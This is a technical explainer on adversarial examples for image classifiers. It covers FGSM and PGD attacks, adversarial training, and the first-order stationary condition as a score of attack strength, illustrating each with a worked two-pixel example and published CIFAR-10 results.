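# Measuring the Strength of Adversarial Examples and Using It to Schedule Adversarial Training

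## What does it mean to call an adversarial example strong?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Typically, the input is an image, and each pixel changes too little for a person to notice. A person still sees a dog, but the model labels it as something else. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They showed photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time, labelled correctly before the change and as ostriches after it.

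Adversarial training, the most widely used defence against adversarial examples, generates them while a network is learning and teaches the network to label them correctly. Its success depends heavily on which examples it uses. A network trained only on poor examples can lose all its accuracy on better ones, so papers often describe examples and attacks as "strong" or "weak". In these papers, "strong" has at least four meanings, which can conflict.

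### A two-pixel classifier

Take a grey image with only two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a classifier that sorts such images into class A and class B. It computes a margin

$$m(x) = 0.3 + 4(x_1-0.5) - (x_2-0.5) - 40(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5)$$

and answers A when the margin is positive, B when it is negative. The product at the end stands in for the nonlinearity of a real network: the effect of one pixel depends on the other. The image (0.5, 0.5) belongs to class A. Its margin is 0.3, so the classifier gets it right, though not by much.

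A loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, which for a class-A image here is $\ell = \ln(1+e^{-m})$, or 0.554 at (0.5, 0.5). The loss gradient gives how fast the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. At this image it is (−1.70, +0.43), so the loss rises if the first pixel is darkened or, more slowly, if the second is brightened. Ordinary training uses the gradient with respect to the network's parameters to lower the loss, while an attack uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to raise it.

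The perturbation budget, ε, limits how far the attack may change an image. Under the most common choice of norm, L-infinity, no pixel may change by more than ε. With ε = 0.1, the two-pixel image may end up anywhere in the square where both pixels lie between 0.4 and 0.6. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. Such small changes can matter because their effects add up across many inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size w shifts its output by εwn when every input moves by ε in the worst direction. The shift grows with n while the largest change to any input stays at ε, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values.

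### The min-max objective

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training problem. In the form that Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, use, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i-x_i^0\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(h_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $h_\theta$ is the network with parameters θ, and $x_i^0$ is the i-th of n training images, with label $y_i$. The inner maximisation searches the budget around each image for the version on which the current network's loss is highest. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those worst versions. According to the survey by Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, min-max formulations of this kind go back to 2015. The version that became the standard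 is that of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, connects the two halves. For a smooth loss, one can find the inner maximiser, hold it fixed, and differentiate the loss there with respect to the parameters to get a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss has kinks and the inner search finds only approximate maximisers. Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training. But if the inner search stops well short of the maximum, the network trains on a milder problem than the one in the formula.

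### FGSM and PGD, with numbers

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x^1 = x^0 + \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(h_\theta(x^0),y)\big)$$

For a linear classifier such as logistic regression, FGSM finds exactly the worst point within the budget. A logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25. For a nonlinear model, FGSM only estimates the worst point from the slope of the loss at the starting point. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), stress that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to produce the best possible result.

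Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and looks at the gradient afresh before each one:

$$x^{k} = \Pi\big(x^{k-1} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\,\ell(h_\theta(x^{k-1}),y))\big)$$

The projection Π moves any pixel that has left the allowed range back to the nearest edge. PGD-K means PGD with K steps.

The attack starts at (0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.06. The gradient signs are (−, +), so the first step leads to (0.44, 0.56), where the loss is 0.624. The gradient there is (−0.74, −0.65). Its second component has changed sign because, with the first pixel darker, darkening the second now increases the loss too. The second step leads to (0.38, 0.50). The first pixel has now moved 0.12, which is more than ε, so the projection returns it to 0.40. At (0.40, 0.50), the margin is −0.1 and the classifier outputs B.

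| Point | Margin | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image (0.50, 0.50) | 0.30 | 0.554 | A |
| FGSM (0.40, 0.60) | 0.20 | 0.598 | A |
| PGD, first step (0.44, 0.56) | 0.14 | 0.624 | A |
| PGD, second step (0.40, 0.50) | −0.10 | 0.744 | B |
| Worst point in the budget (0.40, 0.40) | −0.40 | 0.913 | B |

FGSM overshoots and ends with a lower loss than PGD has after one step, and the classifier still labels the image correctly. Two more PGD steps would reach the point of highest loss. On real networks, PGD is not certain to reach the highest loss, although Mądry and colleagues argued that it does about as well as any gradient-based attack.

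The extra steps add a lot of training time because each needs its own gradient computation. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 55 minutes, while adversarial training with PGD-10 took 2,027 minutes, including 1,813 minutes to make the examples.

### Four senses of "strong"

Zheng and colleagues explicitly define high attack strength as high loss. Wang and colleagues define strength as closeness to the best solution of the inner maximisation, which they measure with a score called the first-order stationary condition. Mądry and colleagues plot accuracy against PGD adversaries "of different strength", where strength is the perturbation budget. Elsewhere in the same paper, they call examples strong if they mislead a model with high confidence and need only a small perturbation,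 which is nearly the reverse. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, rate an attack by how hard it is to defend against.

For a single image, network and budget, high loss and closeness to the maximum agree as measures of strength, because a higher loss means a smaller gap. They can disagree when we compare different images. The image (0.9, 0.1) lies deep inside class A, with a margin of 8.7. FGSM moves it to (0.8, 0.2), the point of highest loss within the budget, where the loss is 0.0045. This example solves the inner problem exactly, but its loss is negligible, less than a hundredth of that of the FGSM example in the table, which fell well short of the 0.913 available to it. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues followed twenty CIFAR-10 examples through successive PGD steps, the losses levelled off at widely different values.

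A larger budget can never lower the highest loss within reach, because the larger square contains the smaller one, but it can lower the loss that a given attack reaches. With ε = 0.2, FGSM moves the image (0.5, 0.5) to (0.3, 0.7), where the loss is 0.341, lower than for the unaltered image. Very large budgets are also meaningless, because once each pixel may move by more than half the brightness range, an attack can turn every image into the same uniform grey, as Mądry and colleagues note.

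When there are more than two classes, a network can have high loss on an example and still classify it correctly, although with two classes any loss above a fixed threshold guarantees a wrong answer. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives a construction that shows the problem, here with ten classes. Suppose one perturbation leaves the network with probability 0.11 on the correct class and at most 0.10 on any other. The answer is still correct, and the cross-entropy is −ln 0.11 = 2.21. Suppose another perturbation puts 0.49 on the correct class and 0.51 on a single wrong one. The answer is then wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first perturbation, which is harmless. Robey and colleagues propose maximising the negative margin instead. This is the score of the highest-scoring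 wrong class minus the score of the correct one, and it is positive exactly when the network errs. The two outputs are invented, so they show that this failure is possible but not how often it affects real attacks.

A separate measure of strength is how hard an attack is to defend against. Kang and colleagues measure this by the best accuracy that adversarial training against an attack can achieve under that same attack, with the network architecture fixed. The attacks they tested include one that overlays simulated fog and one that alters the frequency coefficients of a JPEG-compressed image. Their results show that the size of the distortion alone is a poor guide to how hard an attack is to defend against. On a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, quadrupling the fog distortion from 2,048 to 8,192 (in its own units) lowered the best accuracy from 68.4% to 64.7%, while quadrupling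 the JPEG distortion from 0.5 to 2 lowered it from 72.8% to 1.1%.

The min-max objective minimizes the loss in the worst case within the budget, so the word "strength" is best reserved for how close an example comes to that worst case. In practice, the worst case is hard to find. In the two-pixel case, checking the four corners of the square is enough to find the maximum. With 3,072 pixel values, there are 2 to the power 3,072 corners, and for a deep network the maximum may not be at a corner.

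### Attacks, examples and networks

FGSM is a weak attack, but it produced the strongest possible example on the image (0.9, 0.1). This can happen because an attack is a procedure, and an example is one output of that procedure against one network. Claims about an attack's strength describe its average performance, usually measured by robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under a named attack with a named budget. Clean accuracy is the same share on unaltered images. The larger CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. The attack needs to be named because robust accuracy can differ greatly between attacks. A network of the same design trained on FGSM examples scored 95.1% under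 FGSM, higher than its clean accuracy, and 0.0% under PGD.

The strength of an adversarial example depends as much on the network as on the attack. Suppose a second two-pixel classifier has margin $0.3 + (x_1-0.5) - 4(x_2-0.5)$. It gives the unaltered image the same margin as the first classifier does. But at (0.40, 0.40), the worst point for the first classifier, the second's margin rises to 0.6, so the perturbation moves the image further from being misclassified. The second classifier's worst point is (0.40, 0.60), where FGSM failed against the first. A perturbation exploits the directions in which one set of parameters is sensitive, and another set may be sensitive in different directions.

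The effect of adversarial examples made against one network varies widely when they are used on another. Szegedy and colleagues made minimal distortions that gave a small digit classifier 100% error, but a similar classifier with wider layers had only 6.6% error on the same images. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD examples made against an ordinarily trained network reduced the accuracy of another, independently trained in the same way, to 0.0%, while a PGD-trained network of the same design kept 86.0%, slightly below its clean accuracy. Transferred examples can also cause more errors than examples made against the network itself. The adversarially trained digit network of Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified 17.9% of FGSM examples made against itself and 19.6% of those made against an ordinarily trained version, so for some images FGSM run against the network itself had missed a damaging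 point within the budget.

During training, the "other network" is a later version of the same network. Zheng and colleagues compared the networks at the end of successive epochs (passes through the training data). Examples made for the network from any of the three preceding epochs scored above 0.93 on both of their measures of transfer, where 1 would mean an equal effect on both networks. Early in training, though, the parameters change so fast that old perturbations tend to become useless. An example's strength therefore doesn't last long, and a method that relies on it has to keep measuring it.

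### Strength as a measure of difficulty

Curriculum learning means giving a model easy training material first and harder material later. In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) trained a small network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, starting with only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Test error was lowest when the network trained on only these regular shapes for the first half of the 256 epochs allowed, and clearly lower than when it trained on both sets mixed together throughout. They attributed this to the easy version of a problem having a smoother loss, whose minimum is a good starting point for finding a minimum of the hard version. They left open what makes an example easy. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Chen and Zhu, 2020) describes a curriculum as a difficulty measurer plus a training scheduler. *Disentangling Curriculum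 Learning in NLP* (Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 107 strategies for language tasks, still found no agreement on which measurer or scheduler to use.

Adversarial training has an almost ready-made measure of difficulty, because changing the number or size of the attack steps makes the same image, with the same label, harder or easier to classify. The upper limit of difficulty is the inner maximum, so a schedule that ends there finishes by training on the min-max problem itself. Strength is also relative to the current network, as a measure of difficulty should be when the network keeps changing.

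That dependence on the current network also makes results harder to interpret. An unchanged perturbation usually gets easier as the network improves, so a shift in difficulty over time may come from the scheduler or from the network's own progress. Toborek and colleagues describe this problem for all model-dependent curricula. They add that when a curriculum creates difficulty levels by modifying inputs, the benefit may come from the modified inputs and not from their order. If a network trained on weak and then strong examples is more robust than one trained on strong examples alone, the weak examples may have helped regardless of when they were shown. Separating the two explanations requires a third network, trained on the same mixture in random order.

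## How does the first-order stationary condition score an adversarial example?

The strength of an adversarial example is how close its loss is to the highest possible within the budget, but for a real network nobody knows that highest loss. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids this problem by using only the slope of the loss at the example and the room that the budget leaves in each pixel, both of which an attack can compute. The score is zero or more, and zero means that, judging by the slope alone, no permitted change would raise the loss further.

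### Why the size of the gradient is not enough

When the input is unrestricted, the loss has zero gradient at a smooth peak, so a small gradient suggests that a search has nearly reached one. This test is unreliable under a perturbation budget, because the highest loss within the budget may be at its boundary, where the gradient can still be large, just as the highest point of a fenced field on a hillside is usually at the fence.

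For the two-pixel classifier, for example, the worst image within the budget is (0.40, 0.40), a corner of the permitted square. The L1 norm of the gradient (the sum of the absolute values of its components) is 6.59 there, compared with 2.13 at the unaltered image and 1.35 at the FGSM example that failed to fool the classifier. Anyone who took a small gradient as the sign of success would therefore pick the failed example.

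Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, used the Frank-Wolfe gap, an older quantity from optimisation, because the gradient norm is not a proper test of stationarity under a constraint. Wang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that paper, made the same choice for the same reason a year later.

### The Frank-Wolfe gap

Frank and Wolfe published a method in 1956 for minimising a function over a restricted set. At each step, the method replaces the function with its linear approximation at the current point, finds the point of the set where that approximation is lowest, and moves part of the way there. The gap is the improvement that the approximation predicts for going the whole way. An attack maximises the loss, so the sign flips:

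$$c(x^k)=\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\ \langle x-x^k,\ g\rangle,\qquad g=\nabla_x\,\ell(h_\theta(x^k),y)$$

Here $x^k$ is the example after k attack steps and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of images within ε of the original $x^0$. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is the sum of the component-by-component products of two vectors. The inner product of a change with the gradient is the rise in loss that the linear approximation predicts.

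The score cannot be negative, because staying at $x^k$ is always allowed and gives a predicted change of zero. Lacoste-Julien (2016), in *Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives*, notes that this score, the Frank-Wolfe gap, is zero exactly at stationary points, where no permitted direction gives a first-order improvement. He also proved that the smallest gap over t steps of the Frank-Wolfe method shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, even when the function is not convex. When the point is in the interior of the allowed set, a zero gap means a zero gradient, so the gap extends the zero-gradient test to problems with constraints.

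### The closed form

As written, the definition contains a maximisation of its own, which would be a nuisance to solve for every example. For an L-infinity budget, Wang and colleagues reduce it to a formula:

$$\begin{aligned}
c(x^k)&=\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\langle x-x^k,\,g\rangle\\
&=\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\langle (x-x^0)+(x^0-x^k),\,g\rangle\\
&=\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\langle x-x^0,\,g\rangle-\langle x^k-x^0,\,g\rangle\\
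&=\epsilon\|g\|_1-\langle x^k-x^0,\,g\rangle
\end{aligned}$$

The second line adds and subtracts the original image. The third moves the part that does not depend on x outside the maximisation. The remaining maximisation can be solved separately for each pixel, by moving it up by ε where its gradient component is positive and down by ε where it is negative. Each pixel then contributes ε times the absolute value of its gradient component, so the sum is ε‖g‖₁. The maximising image is $x^0+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g)$, which is the FGSM formula with the gradient taken at the current example instead of the original image.

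For an example with three pixels, let ε = 0.1, the gradient g = (2, −1, 0.5) and the perturbation be (0.1, −0.05, 0). The L1 norm of g is 3.5, so the first term is 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. The second term is 0.1 × 2 + (−0.05) × (−1) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the score is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10.

It helps to rewrite the formula pixel by pixel, with $\delta_i$ for the current change to pixel i:

$$c=\sum_i |g_i|\,\big(\epsilon-\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\delta_i\big)$$

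Each term is a slope multiplied by the distance the pixel can still move in the direction that increases the loss. In the example, the first pixel is already at its limit and contributes nothing, the second has 0.05 left at slope 1, and the third has 0.1 left at slope 0.5. Moving the second and third pixels to their limits gives the corner (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which scores zero if the gradient is still (2, −1, 0.5) there. In a nonlinear network the gradient will have changed, so the attack must compute it again.

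The pixel-by-pixel form also corrects a small gap in the original paper, which lists two ways to score zero: the whole gradient is zero, or every pixel is at the limit its gradient points towards. An example also scores zero if some pixels have zero gradient and the rest are at those limits.

The two-pixel classifier gives these scores:

| Point | Loss | L1 norm of gradient | Score | Loss still to gain |
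|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image (0.50, 0.50) | 0.554 | 2.13 | 0.213 | 0.359 |
| FGSM (0.40, 0.60) | 0.598 | 1.35 | 0.270 | 0.315 |
| PGD, first step (0.44, 0.56) | 0.624 | 1.39 | 0.134 | 0.289 |
| PGD, second step (0.40, 0.50) | 0.744 | 3.67 | 0.157 | 0.169 |
| Worst point in the budget (0.40, 0.40) | 0.913 | 6.59 | 0 | 0 |

FGSM gets the worst score because it moved the second pixel to the wrong limit, leaving the full width of the square, 0.2, still available in the uphill direction. The score also rises slightly between the two PGD steps, even though the loss improves, because the slope steepened faster than the distance left to move shrank.

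PGD already computes the gradient at every point it steps from, so scoring the intermediate points takes almost no extra computation. Only the final point needs one more gradient computation.

### What the score guarantees

If the loss is concave in the input, so that it bends downwards or not at all, the score is an upper limit on the loss still to gain. The proof is short. A concave function never rises above its linear approximation, so for the best image $x^*$ in the budget

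$$\ell(x^*)\ \le\ \ell(x^k)+\langle x^*-x^k,\,g\rangle\ \le\ \ell(x^k)+c(x^k)$$

The second inequality holds because c is the largest value of the inner product within the budget. Subtracting $\ell(x^k)$ gives $\ell(x^*)-\ell(x^k)\le c(x^k)$. Jaggi (2013), in *Revisiting Frank-Wolfe*, gives the corresponding result for minimising a convex function and recommends the gap as a certificate of quality for any optimiser, because computing it doesn't require knowing the optimum.

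The loss still to be gained exceeds this limit in four of the table's cases. At the unaltered image, for example, the score is 0.213, but the loss can still rise by 0.359. This happens because the classifier's loss is not concave, and the gradient gets steeper on the way to the corner.

Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is linear on each of many small regions of the input space, so its cross-entropy loss is convex, not concave, within each region. Logistic regression has a single such region, so the inequality reverses and the loss still to gain is at least c. In a deep network, neither bound holds in general, because the jump to a corner crosses many regions. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) reports that one such jump,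 an FGSM step of 8/255, switched 7.7% of the ReLU units and 20.6% of the max-pooling units, which pass on the largest of several inputs, in a small CIFAR-10 network.

For their theory of training, Wang and colleagues nevertheless assume that the loss is strongly concave within each budget, curving downwards by at least a fixed amount μ in every direction. Under this assumption, an example scoring at most δ would also lie within √(δ/μ) of the true maximiser. A ReLU network cannot satisfy the assumption, since its loss is convex on every linear region, and the same paper describes the inner maximisation as non-concave in general. A weaker result from Lacoste-Julien still holds. If the example lies in a convex part of the budget where the loss is concave, the score limits how much the loss can still increase within that part.

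A high score shows that an attack is unfinished, although a low score doesn't show that it has succeeded. Where the loss is differentiable, it initially rises at rate c as the example moves from $x^k$ towards the maximising corner, so a positive score proves that a better example exists. For a smooth loss, Lacoste-Julien's analysis shows that one Frank-Wolfe step of suitable length raises the loss by at least c²/(2C) when c is no larger than C, a constant that limits how far the loss can deviate from its linear approximation.

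### Tests on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues found that examples with lower scores were stronger in practice. They trained an 8-layer network on PGD-10 examples with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. They then ran the same attack on the test images and sorted the resulting examples by score into 20 groups, from 0.0 to 0.1. The network had lower accuracy and higher average loss on groups with lower scores, and both relationships were close to linear.

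This is decent evidence that the score is informative, though group averages look tidier than individual examples do. The choice of network may also have made the pattern clearer. One they trained with these settings labelled only 66.3% of unaltered test images correctly, so probably few images lay so deep inside the correct class that the gradient vanished. With a more confident network, such images would get low scores even though the network labelled them correctly.

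Over successive PGD steps, the losses of the twenty examples levelled off at different values, but their scores all fell towards zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that the score is a more consistent measure of strength than the loss. It is easier to compare across images, because it has the same target for all of them. But any attack that settles at a stationary point will end with a score near zero, whether or not a much better point exists elsewhere in the budget. The experiment is therefore better evidence of PGD's convergence than of its success in finding the worst case.

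The remaining runs compared whole training procedures. In one set, the training attack took 20 steps, and the step size varied from the full budget to an eighth of it. In the other, the step size was fixed at a sixth of the budget, and the number of steps varied from 10 to 40. The researchers tested each finished network against PGD attacks with the same range of settings, and recorded the scores and losses of the training examples from the last epoch.

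Steps of a half or a quarter of the budget gave the most robust networks, and the scores for those networks clustered most tightly around zero. The distributions of loss were almost the same for every step size, so they didn't show which network would be most robust. Changing the number of steps had little effect on robustness, scores or losses. According to the paper, 12 steps of a sixth of the budget are enough to cross from any starting point to the far edge, so extra steps add little.

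Only the step-size runs favour the score over the loss, since both were equally flat in the step-number runs. The evidence is therefore limited to a handful of networks with one architecture on one dataset, all tested with PGD. The direction of causation is also unclear. Better-converged examples may have made the networks more robust, which is the paper's explanation, but a robust network may also have a smoother loss on which any attack converges more easily. The score depends on the network as well as the attack. In the same paper, an unchanged PGD-10 attack produced higher scores in the middle of training than at epoch 10.

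### Where a low score misleads

The closed form multiplies the slope of the loss by the room left to move, so the score vanishes when the slope does, regardless of where the example is. The image (0.9, 0.1), deep inside class A, scores 0.0006 before any attack. The second PGD step from (0.5, 0.5) fools the classifier but scores 0.157. Judged by the score alone, the unattacked image would be a much stronger adversarial example, and a rule that stopped attacks at a low score would leave it unchanged. Yet the image is not at its maximum loss, which is 0.0043 higher, a gap seven times the score.

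This happens because the cross-entropy gradient contains a small factor. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the margin multiplied by minus the probability of the wrong class, which is about 0.00017 for this image. Robey and colleagues propose maximising the negative margin, and computing the score on that quantity removes the factor. The image then scores 3.7, and an attack can actually lower its margin by 3.3.

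Vanishing gradients are common in networks without adversarial training. Lee and Chandrakasan found many images on which attacks failed only because the loss was nearly zero (below 10⁻⁸), leaving no usable gradient. They repeated the failed attacks with a loss based on the second most likely class, which restores the gradient. For one CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 4/255, accuracy fell from 6.3% to 0.1% under PGD and from 28.7% to 9.9% under FGSM. They did not compute the stationary condition, but its closed form means it must be close to zero on such images.

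A saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, also scores zero. The two-pixel classifier has one at (0.475, 0.60), inside the budget. Both gradient components are zero there, so PGD would not move from it. The loss is 0.598, the classifier still predicts A, and the loss could still rise by 0.315. The FGSM example has the same loss, prediction and remaining gain, but its score is 0.270. *The Frank-Wolfe algorithm* (2023), an introduction to the method, calls points with zero gap "locally optimal", which is misleading for a saddle point like this one.

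A local maximum can be a poor one. If the budget for (0.5, 0.5) grows to 0.2, the corner (0.7, 0.7) scores zero, and every small permitted move from it lowers the loss, which is 1.10 there. The opposite corner, (0.3, 0.3), also scores zero but has a loss of 2.04. A measure that uses only the slope at one point cannot distinguish the two. Lacoste-Julien lists other measures of stationarity, such as the gradient mapping, which is based on how far a projected gradient step would move the point, but they cannot distinguish the two corners either.

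The score can also be too high, because the closed form leaves out the constraint that pixel brightness must stay between 0 and 1, which Chen and colleagues mention in a footnote. Suppose a pixel is already black and the loss would rise if it got darker. If the slope is 1 and ε = 0.1, the pixel adds 0.1 to the score however long the attack runs, although no valid image can make it darker. This can be fixed by measuring how far each pixel can move before it reaches the budget limit or the end of the brightness range, whichever comes first.

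Finally, the score has no fixed scale. Doubling the loss doubles the score, but rescaling the network's outputs has a less predictable effect. If the two-pixel margin is multiplied by ten everywhere, the classifier gives the same answer to every image, and PGD follows the same path because the signs of the gradient do not change. However, the score of the unaltered image rises from 0.213 to 0.237, and that of the second PGD step rises from 0.157 to 2.19. The second PGD step therefore goes from looking better converged than the unaltered image to looking far worse. Large weights can inflate a real network's outputs in this way, as Lee and Chandrakasan note, particularly when training does not penalise them.

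Dividing the score by ε‖g‖₁ would cancel a simple rescaling of the loss or the margin, though the ratio is undefined where the gradient is zero. Without such a correction, a threshold that suits one network may mean something different for another. This fits a practical complaint in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) that anyone who uses the score to control training needs domain knowledge to choose its values for each stage.

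### What affine invariance covers

Wang and colleagues describe their criterion as "affine invariant and not tied to any specific choice of norm". This invariance applies to the coordinates of the input, but not to the scale of the loss.

Suppose one describes the same images in new coordinates $\hat{x}$, with $x=M\hat{x}$ for some matrix M. The gradient in the new coordinates is $M^{\top}g$, and

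$$\langle \hat{x}-\hat{x}^k,\ M^{\top}g\rangle=\langle M(\hat{x}-\hat{x}^k),\ g\rangle=\langle x-x^k,\ g\rangle$$

Rescaling the input coordinates does not change the score, because every inner product keeps its value and so does their maximum. Adding a constant to the coordinates does not change it either, because the constant cancels in the differences. Image software often divides pixel values by a standard deviation, say 0.25. This makes every perturbation four times as large and every gradient component a quarter as large, so the score stays the same, but the L1 norm of the gradient falls to a quarter of its value.

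Rescaling the images leaves the score unchanged only if the function and the permitted set change together. The survey *Frank-Wolfe and friends* (2021) explains this condition for the underlying method. Rescaling the images without rescaling ε creates a different problem and gives a different score. The result also does not cover nonlinear brightness corrections.

The score is also only partly independent of the norm. Its definition uses only a set, so it works for any convex budget, but the norm that defines the budget still affects the score. For a budget on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the first term of the closed form becomes ε‖g‖₂ instead of ε‖g‖₁. In general, this term is ε times the dual norm of the gradient g, which is the largest inner product g can have with a vector of length one in the budget's norm. Scores under different norms or different values of ε are therefore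 not directly comparable.

### Later uses and alternatives

Several later papers use the score unchanged. *AdAUC* (2022) applies it to training on data in which some classes are rare, and *DAC-LoRA* (Umrajkar, 2025) applies it to fine-tuning CLIP, a model that links images with text. Both lower a threshold on the score over time to make training examples stronger. Umrajkar tested the resulting models only against PGD, so those results can't show whether the score missed stronger examples of another kind.

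In *Gradient-Guided Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training*, a separate team, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), replaced the first-order stationary condition. They went back to the L1 norm of the gradient, summed over the training set, because the attack has already computed the gradient. They take a small value to mean that the examples are close to a local maximum. Their supporting theorem assumes that the loss has a point of zero gradient within the budget, but this assumption fails when the maximum lies in a corner. The sum can still be a useful warning. In one run with single-step attacks, it rose sharply at the epoch when the network suddenly lost its robustness to multi-step attacks.

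Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, measure the distortion ratio, which is the Euclidean length of a perturbation divided by the greatest length that fits in the budget. A perturbation with a ratio of 1 is at a corner of the allowed region. For attacks that use the Frank-Wolfe method, they proved that the ratio is high exactly when the gradient signs barely change along the attack's path. On CIFAR-10, such attacks ended close to the corners against adversarially trained networks and further from them against ordinary ones. However, an attack can end at the wrong corner. The failed FGSM example has a ratio of 1, and the stationary condition correctly marks it as unfinished.

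The condition's most informative later use is as a test for gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead attacks and make the network look more robust than it is. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) examines TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on the original and the altered image. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed, and compared accuracy under PGD-10 with accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks in which an input counts as robust only if all four fail. A normal run had 24.4% accuracy under PGD-10 and 20.3% under AutoAttack, while an unstable run had 28.7% and 10.4%. Square Attack, the one attack in the set that uses no gradients, cut the unstable run's accuracy to 12.2% by itself. Under these settings,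 seven out of ten runs showed gradient masking.

During the unstable run, accuracy under PGD-10 barely changed, but the stationary condition jumped. PGD was ending at points where the slope showed that the loss could still increase, a sign of a jagged loss surface. Li and colleagues formally link a positive score to this jaggedness for a single pixel. If PGD has enough steps to reach the edge of the budget but still ends with a positive score, its gradient signs must have disagreed along the way. The researchers also added random noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch whenever the score passed a threshold. Over several seeds, this reduced the average gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack accuracy from 14.7 to 4.5 percentage points, about the same as in normal runs.

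They interpret a smaller score as less gradient masking, which seems right for jagged surfaces but is wrong when vanishing gradients cause the masking. In the networks that Lee and Chandrakasan examined, attacks failed because the gradient was close to zero, which would have made the score close to zero too.

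## How can an attack be compared with the strongest example that exists?

The first-order stationary condition depends only on the slope of the loss at one point, so it can't distinguish a poor local maximum from the best one. Distinguishing them requires either computing the best example exactly with a solver or using the best example found so far as a substitute. Most work of this kind searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the network err, whereas the inner maximisation fixes the perturbation budget and searches for the highest loss.

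### The smallest perturbation that causes an error

For the two-pixel classifier, we again need to check only the four corners of the permitted square. When both pixels of the image (0.5, 0.5) get darker by ε, the margin becomes 0.3 − 3ε − 40ε², which reaches zero at ε = 0.057. At the other corners, the margin reaches zero at a larger ε or not at all. The minimum distance of this image is therefore 0.057, and no attack with a smaller budget can succeed.

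We can now rate other attacks by how much the budget they need exceeds the minimum. Two PGD steps of 0.6ε each, as in the earlier example, first succeed at a budget of 0.075, about a third more than necessary. FGSM fails at every budget because it darkens the first pixel and brightens the second, and along that line the margin never falls below 0.14.

Distance is easier to compare across images and networks than the stationary condition because it is always in the same unit. Multiplying a network's outputs by ten doesn't change it, since the predicted labels stay the same. However, adversarial training minimises the worst loss, which is a slightly different quantity. Two images with the same minimum distance can have very different worst losses at a larger budget.

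### How an exact solver works

A ReLU network is linear within any one on-off pattern of its units, so finding the nearest error there is easy. But 50 units can form about 10¹⁵ patterns. Modern solvers avoid trying them one by one by computing bounds on the network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. If the label stays the same even in the worst case the bounds allow, the solver discards the region. Otherwise, it splits the region and checks each part the same way.

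Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used an early solver called Reluplex. Given a distance δ, Reluplex either finds an image within δ of the original that gets a particular wrong label or proves that none exists. To find the smallest distance at which such an image exists, the researchers started from the distance that an ordinary attack had reached, say 0.042, and tested half of it. A proof that no example exists within 0.021 raises the lower limit to 0.021, while finding an example lowers the upper limit. They repeated this until the limits were within 0.001 of each other, which takes at most six tests from 0.042.

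Each question can take very long to answer. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proved that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has any adversarial example within a given L-infinity budget is NP-complete. The proof constructs networks that compute logical formulas, so attacking the network means solving the formula, and nobody knows a fast method that works for all formulas. This is a worst-case result, and networks trained on photographs may well be easier to check than the networks constructed for the proof.

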